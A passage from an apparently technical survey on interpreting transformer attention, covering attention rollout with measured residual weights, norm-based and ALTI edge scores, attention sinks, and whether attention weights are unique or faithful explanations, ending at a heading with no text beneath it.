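Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, offer an answer to this mismatch. The group, at the University of Hamburg, replaces the fixed half with a weight λ for each layer:

R = (1 − λ)I + λA.

Setting λ to 1 gives the attention-only model of Wu and colleagues, and setting it to ½ gives ordinary rollout. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead measure λ as the model runs. If a layer adds an update U to the old vectors X and gets Y, then

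λ = (‖Y‖ + ‖U‖ − ‖X‖) / (2‖Y‖),

where ‖·‖ is the overall length. The formula averages two ways of crediting the update, by its own length and by the length that it adds to X, and divides by the length of the result. If X has length 10 and U has length 1 in the same direction, λ is 1/11.

The choice of λ makes a large difference even with two layers. In the running example, step 1's share of step 3 is 0.023 with λ = 0.1, 0.115 with λ = ½, and 0.227 with λ = 1. The attention matrix is the same in all three cases and contains no information about which λ is right.

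Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove a more general collapse theorem, under similar limits on the model's projections. If the sum of λ over infinitely many layers is infinite, the first token still ends up with all the influence. If the sum is finite, every position keeps some of its own information. A residual path is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, since a constant λ of ½ gives an infinite sum. Any real model has finitely many layers and so a finite sum, which means the theorem can't separate trained models that collapse from those that don't. Its practical lesson is that the total amount of mixing matters, not just the number of layers.

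If attention is again spread evenly, each layer multiplies the expected distance to the first token by 1 − λ/2. Starting from position 256 in a 36-layer model, the expected distance at the end is practically zero for λ = 1 and 0.008 positions for λ = ½, but 102 positions for λ = 0.05. When the true λ is small, assuming λ = ½ in a deep model can therefore be nearly as wrong as leaving out the residual path (λ = 1).

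At moderate depth, the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while residual paths and encodings such as ALiBi preserve the influence of recent ones. The resulting profile is often U-shaped, with the beginning and end of a text having more influence than the middle. However, Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example in which the middle token has the largest share.

### Comparing the profile with measured influence

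They tested their rollout on ten language models of 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE. They ran each model on three collections of text, for 30 combinations in total, all with inputs of 256 tokens. For each text, they used gradients to measure how sensitive the probability of the predicted next token was to a small change in each input vector. They then averaged the results over many texts to get one influence profile for each combination.

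They compared profiles by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Because gradients are only a proxy for influence, they repeated the test on one collection by setting each input vector to zero in turn and recording how much the predicted token's score changed.

| Mixing rule | Mean distance, gradients | Mean distance, blank-out |
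|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Fixed half (λ = ½) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured λ | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The two measures of influence were 0.06 apart on average, and the measured-λ rollout was not much further than that from either one. The agreement also held at 2,048 tokens, although the fixed half did almost as well as measured λ for some ALiBi models at that length. For the smaller BLOOM model, the distances were 0.15 with the fixed half and 0.14 with measured λ.

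The drop from about 0.6 to 0.09 is less impressive than it looks, because the first two rules put nearly all the influence on the first token. The distance between such a profile and the measured one is just the average position of the measured influence, about 62% of the way through the text. A flat profile, which gives every position the same share and requires no model, would be at least 0.12 away. Comparing the measured-λ rollout with a flat profile would therefore be a more demanding test, but the published comparisons do not include that baseline.

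The result also depends on the formula for λ. A simpler formula, which divides the length of the update by the sum of the lengths of U and X, gave a mean distance of 0.24 on one collection, compared with 0.10 for the main formula. The simpler formula was better for three of the five ALiBi models and much worse for all the RoPE models.

For a stronger test, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied every attention update in six of the models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted from the original measurements how the influence of the first and last 26 positions would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predictions are not independent, since weaker attention should always shift influence towards recent tokens. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In one MPT model, weakening attention was predicted to raise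 the last 26 positions' share of influence by 8.9 percentage points, but it rose by 1.6. Changing the updates also changes the attention weights in later layers, which the predictions held fixed.

### A profile without any content

The ALiBi results are the most informative about what an attention graph can explain, because Herasimchyk and colleagues made the graph independent of what the text says. They set every query-key score to zero, leaving only the causal mask and the distance penalties, so the attention matrix was the same for every text of a given length. Combined with the average measured λ, this matrix still predicted the influence profile to within 0.02 to 0.15 on the main collection.

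Paths through the graph can explain why a model tends to favour the start and end of its input, but not why it used one particular sentence, because the path-based prediction would be the same if that sentence said something else. The results are good evidence about average position bias, but they do not establish that this bias causes "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to make poorer use of information in the middle of a long input. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that link to future work.

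In the RoPE models, they could not remove the content by setting the queries and keys to zero, because RoPE encodes position by rotating those vectors and the positional signal would have been lost too. They therefore built a different matrix. For each edge, they added up the vectors that all the heads send along it, after the value and output projections, and measured how much shorter the whole update would be without their sum. They then averaged the resulting shares over many texts. The success with RoPE models therefore supports a graph of contributions, not the raw attention graph, whose weights leave out the size and direction of what each edge carries.

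### Too much information in one vector

A path through the graph does not guarantee that a token's information arrives in usable form. One such failure, known in graph neural network research as over-squashing, occurs when a node has to compress information from too many others into a vector of fixed size. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes how the number of nodes that feed into one vector can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If every node has k neighbours, about k² nodes contribute after two layers and k³ after three.

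A standard bound, which Lee takes from earlier work, limits how sensitive a node i can be to a node s that is r steps away:

sensitivity after r layers ≤ (αβ)^r (A^r)_is,

where α and β limit how sharply the network's learned functions can change. The last factor is the same sum over paths as in rollout without a residual path. But the bound assumes a fixed graph, which a transformer does not have, so a small rollout share does not by itself prove that the output is insensitive to a token.

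Over-squashing takes a different form in causal attention. Every earlier position is only one step away, but a single vector at the last position has to hold everything needed to predict the next token. Suppose a head attends evenly to 1,000 positions that all have the value 1, so its output is 1. Changing the next-to-last value to 0 lowers the output to 0.999. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 0.999 rounds to 1, so the difference disappears.

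In *Transformers Need Glasses!* (2024), Barbero and colleagues studied over-squashing in language tasks. Wu and colleagues cite these results as consistent with the path theory, in which information near the end of a sequence becomes harder to distinguish as the model concentrates on the beginning. In the attention-only case, this happens because the last token has only one path to the last position, through its own self-loop in every layer. With even attention over 256 tokens, its share after two layers is 1 in 65,536. Residual paths help preserve the last token's information by carrying its vector forward at every layer. They help less with the token just before it, whose information must cross an edge to reach the last position.

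### Routes and influence

Rollout describes the routes information can take, not what the output depends on. *AtMan* objects that rollout "disregards the output distribution". If a model gives "Paris" 60% and "London" 30%, rollout produces the same set of shares for both words, even if different parts of the text favoured each. In a test on questions about text passages, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1 in picking out the relevant parts, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method. This comparison comes from the paper for a competing method, which had to adapt rollout to causal models. The test also measures agreement with labelled answers, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

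A share can give the wrong size for the change in the output, as it did when x₁ rose from 1 to 3, and it can even give the wrong direction. Judging by step 1's share of 0.117 in one layer, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 should raise the output at step 3 by about 0.012. The output instead falls from 1.851 to 1.843. The larger x₁ increases the attention on step 1, whose value is below the average that the head was computing, and this lowers the output by more than the increase in the value raises it. Multiplying such shares over many layers does not correct the error.

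A missing path is much stronger evidence than an existing one. In a model whose heads all use a window of 4,096 tokens, information can move at most 4,095 positions per layer. After two layers, a position's vector therefore cannot depend on any token more than 8,190 positions back, whatever the values, MLPs or attention weights are.

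## What an edge carries: values and attention sinks

We score a path by multiplying the attention weights along it, but an edge with a large weight adds little to a head's output if the value vector at its start is close to zero, as in the electricity example. To find such edges, we have to measure the value vectors too.

### Weight times value

Let f(x_j) be the vector at position j after the head's value and output projections. The head adds

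Σ_j A_ij f(x_j)

to position i. The edge from j to i therefore carries the vector A_ij f(x_j), whose length, or norm, is A_ij times the norm of f(x_j). A weight of 0.9 on a vector of norm 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of norm 1 contributes 0.1, about 11 times as much. In the running example, step 2 puts half of its attention on itself, but its value is 0, so that self-loop contributes nothing.

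In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed using these norms as the edge weights. They tested the idea on BERT, a language model without a causal mask, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT marks the end of each paragraph with a separator token, which receives very large attention weights. Most of that attention disappears when norms replace weights. Separators with larger weights tended to have an f(x) with a smaller norm (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely offset each other. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06.

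The finding helped explain why changing the attention to separators hardly affected BERT's predictions, as earlier researchers had noticed. They had guessed that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing to add. A head's weights must sum to 1, but it can still add little by putting them on separators, because their vectors are small.

For most other tokens, the correction is smaller. On average over the heads, the standard deviation of the norms was 22% of their mean. Rarer words tended to have larger vectors, but the attention weights showed almost no relation to word frequency.

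Kobayashi and colleagues also studied a German-to-English translation model, in which each English word attends to the German sentence. They aligned the words by linking each English word to the German word with the heaviest edge, then compared the result with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when edges were measured by weights and 25.0% when they were measured by norms. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. But the average over all layers was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with norms, so most layers align words badly with either measure. Agreement with a reference alignment shows that the edges are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model's computation.

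### The residual path and layer normalisation

The norms above leave out the vector that a position already had. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual path and the layer normalisation that follows it in BERT. Normalisation divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If we hold that number fixed once the model has computed it, the output splits exactly into one vector for each input position, plus a constant. They used this to estimate how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions:

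| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and values | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with a fixed half for the residual path | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, values and the residual path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In BERT's full calculation, about four-fifths of the result at each position comes from the position itself, although the attention weights alone make it look as if almost all of it comes from the context. Rollout assumes that a fixed half comes from the context, which overstates the mixing by a factor of about 2.6. An attention graph can therefore have the right proportions and still describe only a small part of what happens to a vector.

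Including more of the layer in the edge weights can make them agree less with other measures of importance. *GlobEnc* (2022) combined several kinds of edge weight across layers by rollout and compared the results with gradients in a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film-review sentences. The correlation was −0.11 for attention weights and 0.44 for norms. Adding the residual path and the first normalisation to the norms lowered the correlation to −0.21, and also adding the normalisation after the MLP raised it to 0.77.

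### Direction and cancellation

Norms also ignore direction. Suppose three edges deliver the numbers 5, −5 and 0.1. The first two cancel, so the output is 0.1, but they account for 99% of the sum of the norms.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, designed a method called ALTI to deal with this. It splits the output y_i into the same vectors as the 2021 method, with the residual path included, and asks how close each one is to the whole. If T_j is the vector from position j, its score is

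max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_j‖),

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues chose this over the usual length because squaring lets a few unusually large entries dominate. ALTI divides each score by the total for position i and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does.

In the example with 5, −5 and 0.1, ALTI gives the third edge a share of 100% and the other two a share of zero. That describes the sum better, but deleting the first edge alone would change the output from 0.1 to −4.9. A share of zero therefore does not mean that an edge can be deleted without changing the output.

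To test the method, Ferrando and colleagues deleted the words that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. A bigger drop means that the method found words that mattered more. For BERT, the average drops were:

| Method | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
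| Rollout of norms, with residual path and normalisation | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI did best throughout, including on two other models, which is good evidence for correcting the edges before multiplying them. However, the test cannot confirm any single edge, because it scores whole words after rollout. Ferrando and colleagues also found that adding the normalisation after the MLP made a negligible difference to ALTI, which suggests that the normalisation's large effect in *GlobEnc* depended on the use of norms.

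ALTI still omits the MLP and the final classifier. Its shares are never negative, so a word that counted against the answer looks the same as one that counted for it. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) carries the separate vectors through every layer instead of reducing each edge to one number, and passes them through the classifier to get a signed contribution to each possible answer. It handles the MLP by replacing each nonlinear function with a line through the origin that matches the function's output at the actual input.

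The line makes the contributions add up correctly, but it can miss a word's influence. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for any negative input, and two words contribute 2 and −3 to it. The total is −1 and the output is 0, so the line is flat and both words get a contribution of 0. Without the second word, the unit would have output 2. DecompX also takes the attention weights as given, so it does not count a word's effect on them.

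*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) covers the whole layer by setting one position's value vector to zero and measuring how much the other positions' vectors change. This is an experiment on the model rather than a decomposition of its output.

### How attention sinks came to light

BERT's separators are an early example of what researchers now call attention sinks. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the name while trying to run language models on endless text with limited memory. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the latest ones. With Llama-2-13B and a book of 65,000 tokens, this failed badly:

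| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked nearly as well as the original words, so the position of the first tokens mattered, not their meaning. Xiao and colleagues traced the failure to the softmax denominator. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, dropping that token multiplies all the other weights by 10. When the first token's value is close to zero, the head's output also becomes about 10 times as large, and later layers never received such vectors in training.

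Xiao and colleagues proposed that a head's attention weight must go somewhere even when no token is a good match, because softmax cannot give every token a weight of zero. Under a causal mask, the first tokens are well suited to receiving this weight because nearly every position can attend to them.

### When sinks form

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads met this test on ordinary text and 91% did on random tokens. The first token's value vectors were much smaller than those of other tokens. In small models the group trained, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, but did not appear when there was too little training data.

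Two of their experiments support the softmax explanation. In the first, they gave each head an extra key whose value was always zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in 73% of heads, and the model's loss stayed practically the same. In the second, they made the extra value large, and the sink moved back to the first token, presumably because attending to the extra key was no longer harmless.

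The second experiment replaced softmax with sigmoid weights that need not sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 brought sinks back in a smaller model.

### Do sinks serve a purpose?

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing, the excessive averaging behind rank collapse and over-smoothing. If a sink reduces every other weight to a tenth of its former value, a path across two such edges carries a hundredth as much, so a change in one token affects other tokens less.

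One head in Gemma 7B, for example, attends strongly to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector in the head and the beginning-of-sequence token has the smallest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

When Barbero and colleagues removed the opening marker from a prompt to Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word spread much further through the model. They expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Small models had practically no sinks when trained on 128-token texts but many when trained on longer ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the opening marker at least 0.8 of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

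The trend with size is the weaker result because it comes from three models and a strict threshold. Using a threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues found a clear trend in only one of five model families. But nearly every head in some of these models already passed that threshold, which left little room for an increase.

Removing the opening marker from a model that had always seen it in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so that model had come to depend on its sink. But the sigmoid models did nearly as well without sinks, so language models in general do not need them. Both results are consistent with the idea that a head benefits from being able to do nothing, and that a softmax head learns to do this by using a sink.

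### Removing sinks

If that is right, giving heads another way to switch off should remove the sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the receiving position's own vector. In their best version, every entry of the output has its own gate. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Gating also improved the models, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 in one with 15 billion parameters. The best of the ungated models that they enlarged in other ways reached 5.953.

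A gated model's attention matrix is not necessarily a better guide to what the edges carry, even though it looks cleaner. The gate acts after the head has mixed the values, so a row of A still sums to 1 when the gate turns the head off. With a gate of 0.01, an edge of weight 0.9 on a value of norm 1 delivers 0.009, the same as the sink in the first example. But this edge may join two ordinary words, which makes it look meaningful. In a gated model, the norm of an edge must therefore include the gate.

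Some newer designs have fewer layers that can be read as a graph. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one that combines three layers of linear attention with one layer of gated attention over the full text. The linear layers keep a running state of fixed size and have no softmax matrix.

### An empty position or a store of information

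The same paper reports two interpretations of sinks. In one, a sink is a null position that a head attends to when no token is relevant. In the other, it is a staging area, where the model stores information for later use. If the second interpretation is right, deleting sinks from the graph would remove real routes for information.

Under a causal mask, the first position cannot be a staging area for information about the rest of the text, because it attends only to itself. Its vector in every layer therefore depends only on the first token. If every text opens with the same marker, then in each head the edges from that marker carry the same value vector for every text. Only the weights vary, and a larger weight mainly shows that the head is taking less from other tokens.

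Sinks at other positions are harder to judge. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on texts whose first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second token. Vision transformers usually have no causal mask, so a sink in one of them can collect information from the whole image. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that registers, extra positions added to these models to absorb attention and serve as workspace, can become sinks. It also notes that similar-looking sinks may result from different computations.

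*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found sinks among the image tokens in seven of ten models that answer questions about pictures. In the layer where they were strongest, these sinks received between a quarter and four-fifths of the attention to the image. Whether a model had them depended largely on the language model inside it. A bright spot on an attention map may therefore have little to do with what is in that part of the picture.

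### Effects on graph measures

Suppose a head processes 100 tokens, and every token after the first attends to the first with a weight of 0.8. The first token's outgoing weight is then 1 + 99 × 0.8, or 80.2, while the others average 0.2. Any centrality measure based on these weights will rank the first token far ahead, whatever the text is about. But if the first token's value vector has a norm of 0.01 and the others have a norm of 1, its share of the total falls from 80% to about 4% when each edge is measured by the norm of its weighted value vector instead of by its weight.

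Other measures fail in less obvious ways. In this example, a threshold of 0.05 would keep every edge from the first token. If we ignore direction, the graph would then always be connected, with no two tokens more than two steps apart. Row entropy, often used to measure how focused a head is, would be low because the head is nearly off. Rollout multiplies the raw weights, so it counts the sink as a source of influence and collapses onto the first position faster.

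Averaging the heads does not help when most of them have the same sink, because the average graph then mostly shows that sink. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the opening marker in a typical prompt. In such a model, a difference between the average graphs of two texts may only mean that more heads were inactive on one of them.

A strong sink does not prove that a head is idle, either. Viganò and colleagues show a head that gives a large share of its attention to a sink but still moves information between other tokens. Several graph-based measures scored it about the same as a head that attended only to the sink.

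### Checking a result for sinks

Before interpreting a degree, a centrality or an average over heads, one can check how much of it comes from sinks:

1. For each position, average the attention it receives from itself and all later positions, as Gu and colleagues do. A plain column sum would favour early tokens. Check every position and not just the first, but ignore the last few, whose averages rest on very few rows.
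2. Compare the norm of f(x) at each suspected sink with the norms elsewhere. If it is not small, the sink may carry information, and deleting it is hard to justify.
3. Recompute the measure without the sink, and again with the norm of A_ij f(x_j) as the edge weight. To combine heads, add their vectors for each edge before taking the norm, because vectors from different heads can cancel.
4. Run the model on random tokens of the same number and recompute the measure. Sinks survive this change, so a value that hardly moves is probably not about the text.

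Step 3 deletes the token from the graph after the model has run. Deleting it from the input would change the model's computation, with results like the perplexity of 5,158.

Rescaling the rows after a deletion can mislead, as it did with self-loops. Take an invented row for the word "cats", with an opening marker as the sink:

| | Marker | dogs | chase | cats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1 |
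| Norm of f(x) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weight times norm | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| Marker removed, row rescaled | | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 |

Both corrections make "chase" the main source. But the rescaled row would look the same if the marker had received 0.999 of the attention and the head had done almost nothing, so it is safer to leave the rows unscaled. Comparing norms across layers has a similar problem, because the receiving position's existing vector may differ in size from layer to layer. A comparison between layers should therefore divide each norm by the norm of that vector.

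## Testing attention weights as explanations by substituting other weights

Measuring what an edge carries does not show that the head needed that edge, because a different graph might have given the same answer. Suppose a position attends to three time steps whose values are 1, 2 and 3:

| Weight on step 1 | Weight on step 2 | Weight on step 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 |
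| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 2 |

The edge from step 2 is the heaviest in the first graph and the lightest in the second. The rest of the model receives the number 2 either way, so the final answer would be the same.

### How many other graphs there are

Going from the first row to the second changes the weights by 0.25, −0.5 and 0.25. These changes sum to 0, so the weights still sum to 1. The output also stays the same, because 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 0. Adding any multiple of these changes preserves both sums as long as no weight becomes negative, so infinitely many graphs between (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) give the same output.

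Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out in general when different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose a position attends to n positions and each value vector has d_v numbers. New weights have to reproduce the d_v numbers of the output and sum to 1, which makes d_v + 1 equations for n unknown weights. If n is greater than d_v + 1, there are at least n − d_v − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive.

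In BERT and the original transformer, each value vector has 64 numbers, so once a position attends to 66 or more positions, other weights produce the same output. At 1,000 positions, there are at least 935 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. Under a causal mask, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the first 65 tokens can have unique weights.

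How far the weights can move without changing the output depends on their starting values. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are already close to zero and can't fall much. In the example, only the weights (1, 0, 0) give an output of 1.

Brunner and colleagues propose a corrected matrix called effective attention, which removes from each row of A the component that has no effect on the output. Both rows of the example then become (0.143, 0.286, 0.429), which also gives 2. This makes the weights for a given output unique, but they are not the weights the head applied. Both original rows give steps 1 and 3 equal weight, whereas effective attention gives step 3 three times the weight of step 1 because its value is three times as large. The entries in a row can also be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects to this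 and proposes a different correction that keeps each row a probability distribution.

In BERT, effective attention was identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as texts grew to 128 tokens. The heavy raw attention to separator tokens in the middle layers was absent from effective attention. This fits the earlier finding that separators have small value vectors, since effective attention gives little weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

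### Whether a head can produce them

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out a gap in this argument. A head's attention weights cannot be set freely, because they have to be computed from queries and keys.

Whether the head can produce the alternative weights depends on the keys. In the example, suppose that queries and keys are single numbers and that the three keys are 1, 2 and 3. A query q then gives scores of q, 2q and 3q. The head outputs 2 only when q = 0, which puts a weight of one third on each step, so it cannot produce either row of the table. If the keys are 0, 1 and 0 instead, the scores are 0, q and 0, and the head outputs 2 for every query. A query of 1.10 gives the first row and a query of −1.50 gives the second.

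Rank limits which whole attention matrices a head can produce. If queries and keys have d_k numbers each, the matrix of scores has rank at most d_k. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews with d_k = 64 and sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices by Brunner and colleagues' method and calculated the scores that would produce them. Every alternative required a score matrix of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

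Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the alternatives at random, though, and random matrices nearly always have the highest possible rank. The experiment therefore shows that the model cannot produce a typical alternative, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. They conclude that the weights can still be non-unique.

They suggested shortening the keys to make the weights closer to unique, and tested this on ten text classification tasks. One-layer models with single-number keys were more accurate than models with 64-number keys on every task, for example 88.4% against 80.3% on film reviews. The results might mean that shorter keys improve interpretability without reducing accuracy, or that the tasks barely need attention, which would make them poor tests of whether attention explains anything. The same doubt about the tasks had come up two years earlier.

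### The dispute over recurrent classifiers

In 2019, most of the argument concerned an older kind of model, in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model classifies the text from that average. The attention graph is a star, with one edge from each word to a single output node.

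Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For recurrent models, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes. They also ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the prediction, and the average τ between this ranking and attention ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. The gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

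Agreement with gradients was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in simpler models that process each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the difference. The vector at "waste" can contain information from the whole review, so a heavy weight on it doesn't necessarily mean that the word "waste" matters. The same problem affects every layer of a transformer after the first.

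Next, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times while keeping the word vectors fixed. In many texts where one word had a large weight, the typical change in the prediction was small. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. The weights they found were often close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the largest weight moved from "waste" to "was", yet the model gave the review a 1% chance of being positive both times.

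The counting argument explains why such substitutes are easy to find. In these models, the final layer assigns each word vector a single number, like the values 1, 2 and 3 in the example, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of those numbers. Film reviews in the data average 179 words, which leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the prediction. If the recurrent network has spread a review's negative tone to every word vector, almost any weights will give about the same prediction.

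The exception was hospital records that the model classed as showing diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed the predictions for these records a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that kept the predictions nearly the same. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost settle the diagnosis, so the model loses the evidence when it stops attending to them. A substitution test can therefore support attention as an explanation when the evidence is in a few places.

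Substitute weights may also give essentially the same explanation as the original weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces a question-answering example in which both John and Sandra travel to the garden. In tasks like this, attention can move from one mention of the right word to another without affecting the answer, but that does not mean the word was unimportant.

Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and continued down the ranking until the classifier changed its decision. If attention identified the words that mattered, a few removals should have been enough. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but removing weights in an order based on gradients often changed the decision after fewer removals. Serrano and Smith concluded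 that attention predicts importance only noisily.

### Baselines and whole-model adversaries

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for one text at a time, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, and the same parameters have to work for every text.

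They therefore trained complete adversarial models, rewarding each one for matching the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. They also trained models that weighted every word equally. The table gives F1, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier. The last column gives the average distance between the adversary's weights and the original ones, which can be at most 0.69.

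| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights | Adversary | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |
| Short film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| News, business or world | 0.964 | 0.960 | | |
| Posts, baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | | |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two tasks because learned attention adds almost nothing on them. If a model does as well with equal weights as with learned ones, it is no surprise that other weights also work. Comparing the two takes little effort, and anyone who uses a substitution test should do it first.

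On the other four tasks, the adversaries matched the original model's accuracy, and their predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average. Different graphs can therefore support nearly the same predictions even when one set of parameters has to produce the graphs for every text. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found that this was harder than changing the weights separately for each text. At the same distance from the original weights, a whole model's predictions differed more from the original's than the earlier search suggested.

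They also measured how much the weights vary without an adversary, by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For short film-review sentences, the weights were similar across the eight models. For records of patients without diabetes, the weights differed a lot, so substitute weights that differ by the same amount are weak evidence of anything unusual. A graph that changes with the starting values cannot be the only way to solve the task.

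One more test asked whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that looks at each word separately, then averages the results with weights taken from another model. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
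| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original model's weights helped the simple network more than weights it learned for itself, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks. Most of the adversaries in this test were further from the original models than those in the first table, and the diabetes adversary's own F1 had fallen to 0.690. But the film-review adversary still scored 0.905 on its own, so inaccuracy cannot explain why its weights performed so poorly in the simple network.

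This test measures whether attention weights are useful to another network, not whether they are faithful to the model that produced them. A recurrent adversary can copy information from "brilliant" into the vector at "and", then put a large weight on "and". That weight is useless to a network that receives only the word "and" at that position, but it correctly shows which vector the adversary takes its information from.

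The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a recurrent classifier's prediction often does not require the attention weights it used, so a large weight on a word is not enough to show that the word caused the prediction. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words. They also confirmed that adversarial weights exist, and advised caution about treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

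Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. That seems right if the explanation only has to be plausible, but they accept that it is a problem for faithful explanation when very different weights can produce the same prediction.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

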